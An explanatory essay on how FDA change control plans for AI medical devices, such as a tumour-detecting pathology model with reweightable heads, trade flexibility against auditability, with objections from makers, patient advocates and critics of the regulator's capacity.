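An auditor would learn from a list of approved heads which parts a hospital may use. From a plan, the auditor also learns which setting the hospital may run and what that setting had to achieve first. If the plan requires a local test, the same coefficients might pass at one hospital and fail at another, even if both have the same approved heads.

The plan also produces evidence of coverage failures, because the maker has to record the failed test when no permitted setting passes at a hospital. Several failures at hospitals with the same scanner would suggest that the heads lack something those images require. With a list alone, the hospital might run the best available setting, and the coefficients would look normal.

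Unlike a fixed list of components, a plan can let FDA approve part of the remedy in advance. FDA considers retraining on new data of the same kind to be one of the suitable changes, so the maker could ask to train a fourth head for new scanners under a set protocol. If the new head passed the protocol's tests, it would need no separate submission.

This flexibility weakens the guarantee. With fixed heads, an auditor can work out before release which tumours the system will detect under every setting. If the plan allows a new head, that result no longer holds, and safety depends on whether the protocol detects a bad head. A maker could combine the two methods by letting hospitals reweight the fixed heads automatically and adding new heads only after slower tests and human review.

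### Objections from makers and on behalf of patients

Supporters of plans argue that one-time approval is a poor fit for AI. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* points out that fixed validation assumes a system will stay the same, but AI models may change as new data arrive. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulation could delay useful improvements to surgical systems.

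A maker can only plan for changes it can predict. The maker of the intensive-care monitor found a valuable new ability by following its own protocol, but couldn't advertise it without another submission. A broader plan might have covered the ability, but it would have needed more evidence at the start, perhaps for changes the maker never made. FDA's rule is still reasonable in this case, because predicting an emergency is a different claim from detecting one and needs a different test.

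Business groups are making a similar argument about generative AI, on which FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a mistake would be. By that standard, reweighting a model that only advises a pathologist would need less evidence than reweighting one that reports results by itself.

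For patients, the main weakness is that outsiders can check very little. The pass marks and failed tests are mostly in the maker's own records, and public summaries often leave out basic facts. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 43.5 per cent of summaries for AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 reported patients' sex and only 15.5 per cent reported race or ethnicity. If a reweighted model became less accurate for one group, an outside researcher would often have no baseline for comparison.

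Allowing makers to repeat a failed test creates another risk. Suppose a bad setting has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the maker could always find a reason to test again on fresh slides, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts would be about 23 per cent. FDA allows repeat tests only after failures unrelated to the plan, but the maker carries out the analysis that decides whether a failure qualifies. Requiring the maker to report every attempt would make abuse easier to detect.

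Some critics want oversight to extend beyond the device. *From Bench to Bedside* proposes a "true lifecycle approach" to health care AI and contrasts it with the FDA's approach, which centres on the device from design to use. A wider view could help in the hospital example, where the result depends on local scanners, labels and staff as well as on the model.

Plans also place a great deal of responsibility on one review. An FDA reviewer who misses a flaw in a protocol may approve every later change that passes that protocol, at every hospital. According to a ProPublica analysis cited by The FDA Group, FDA's device centre lost more than a fifth of its staff between the start of the Trump administration and late August 2025. Plans help a smaller agency by reducing the number of later submissions, but its reviewers must make harder judgements at the start.
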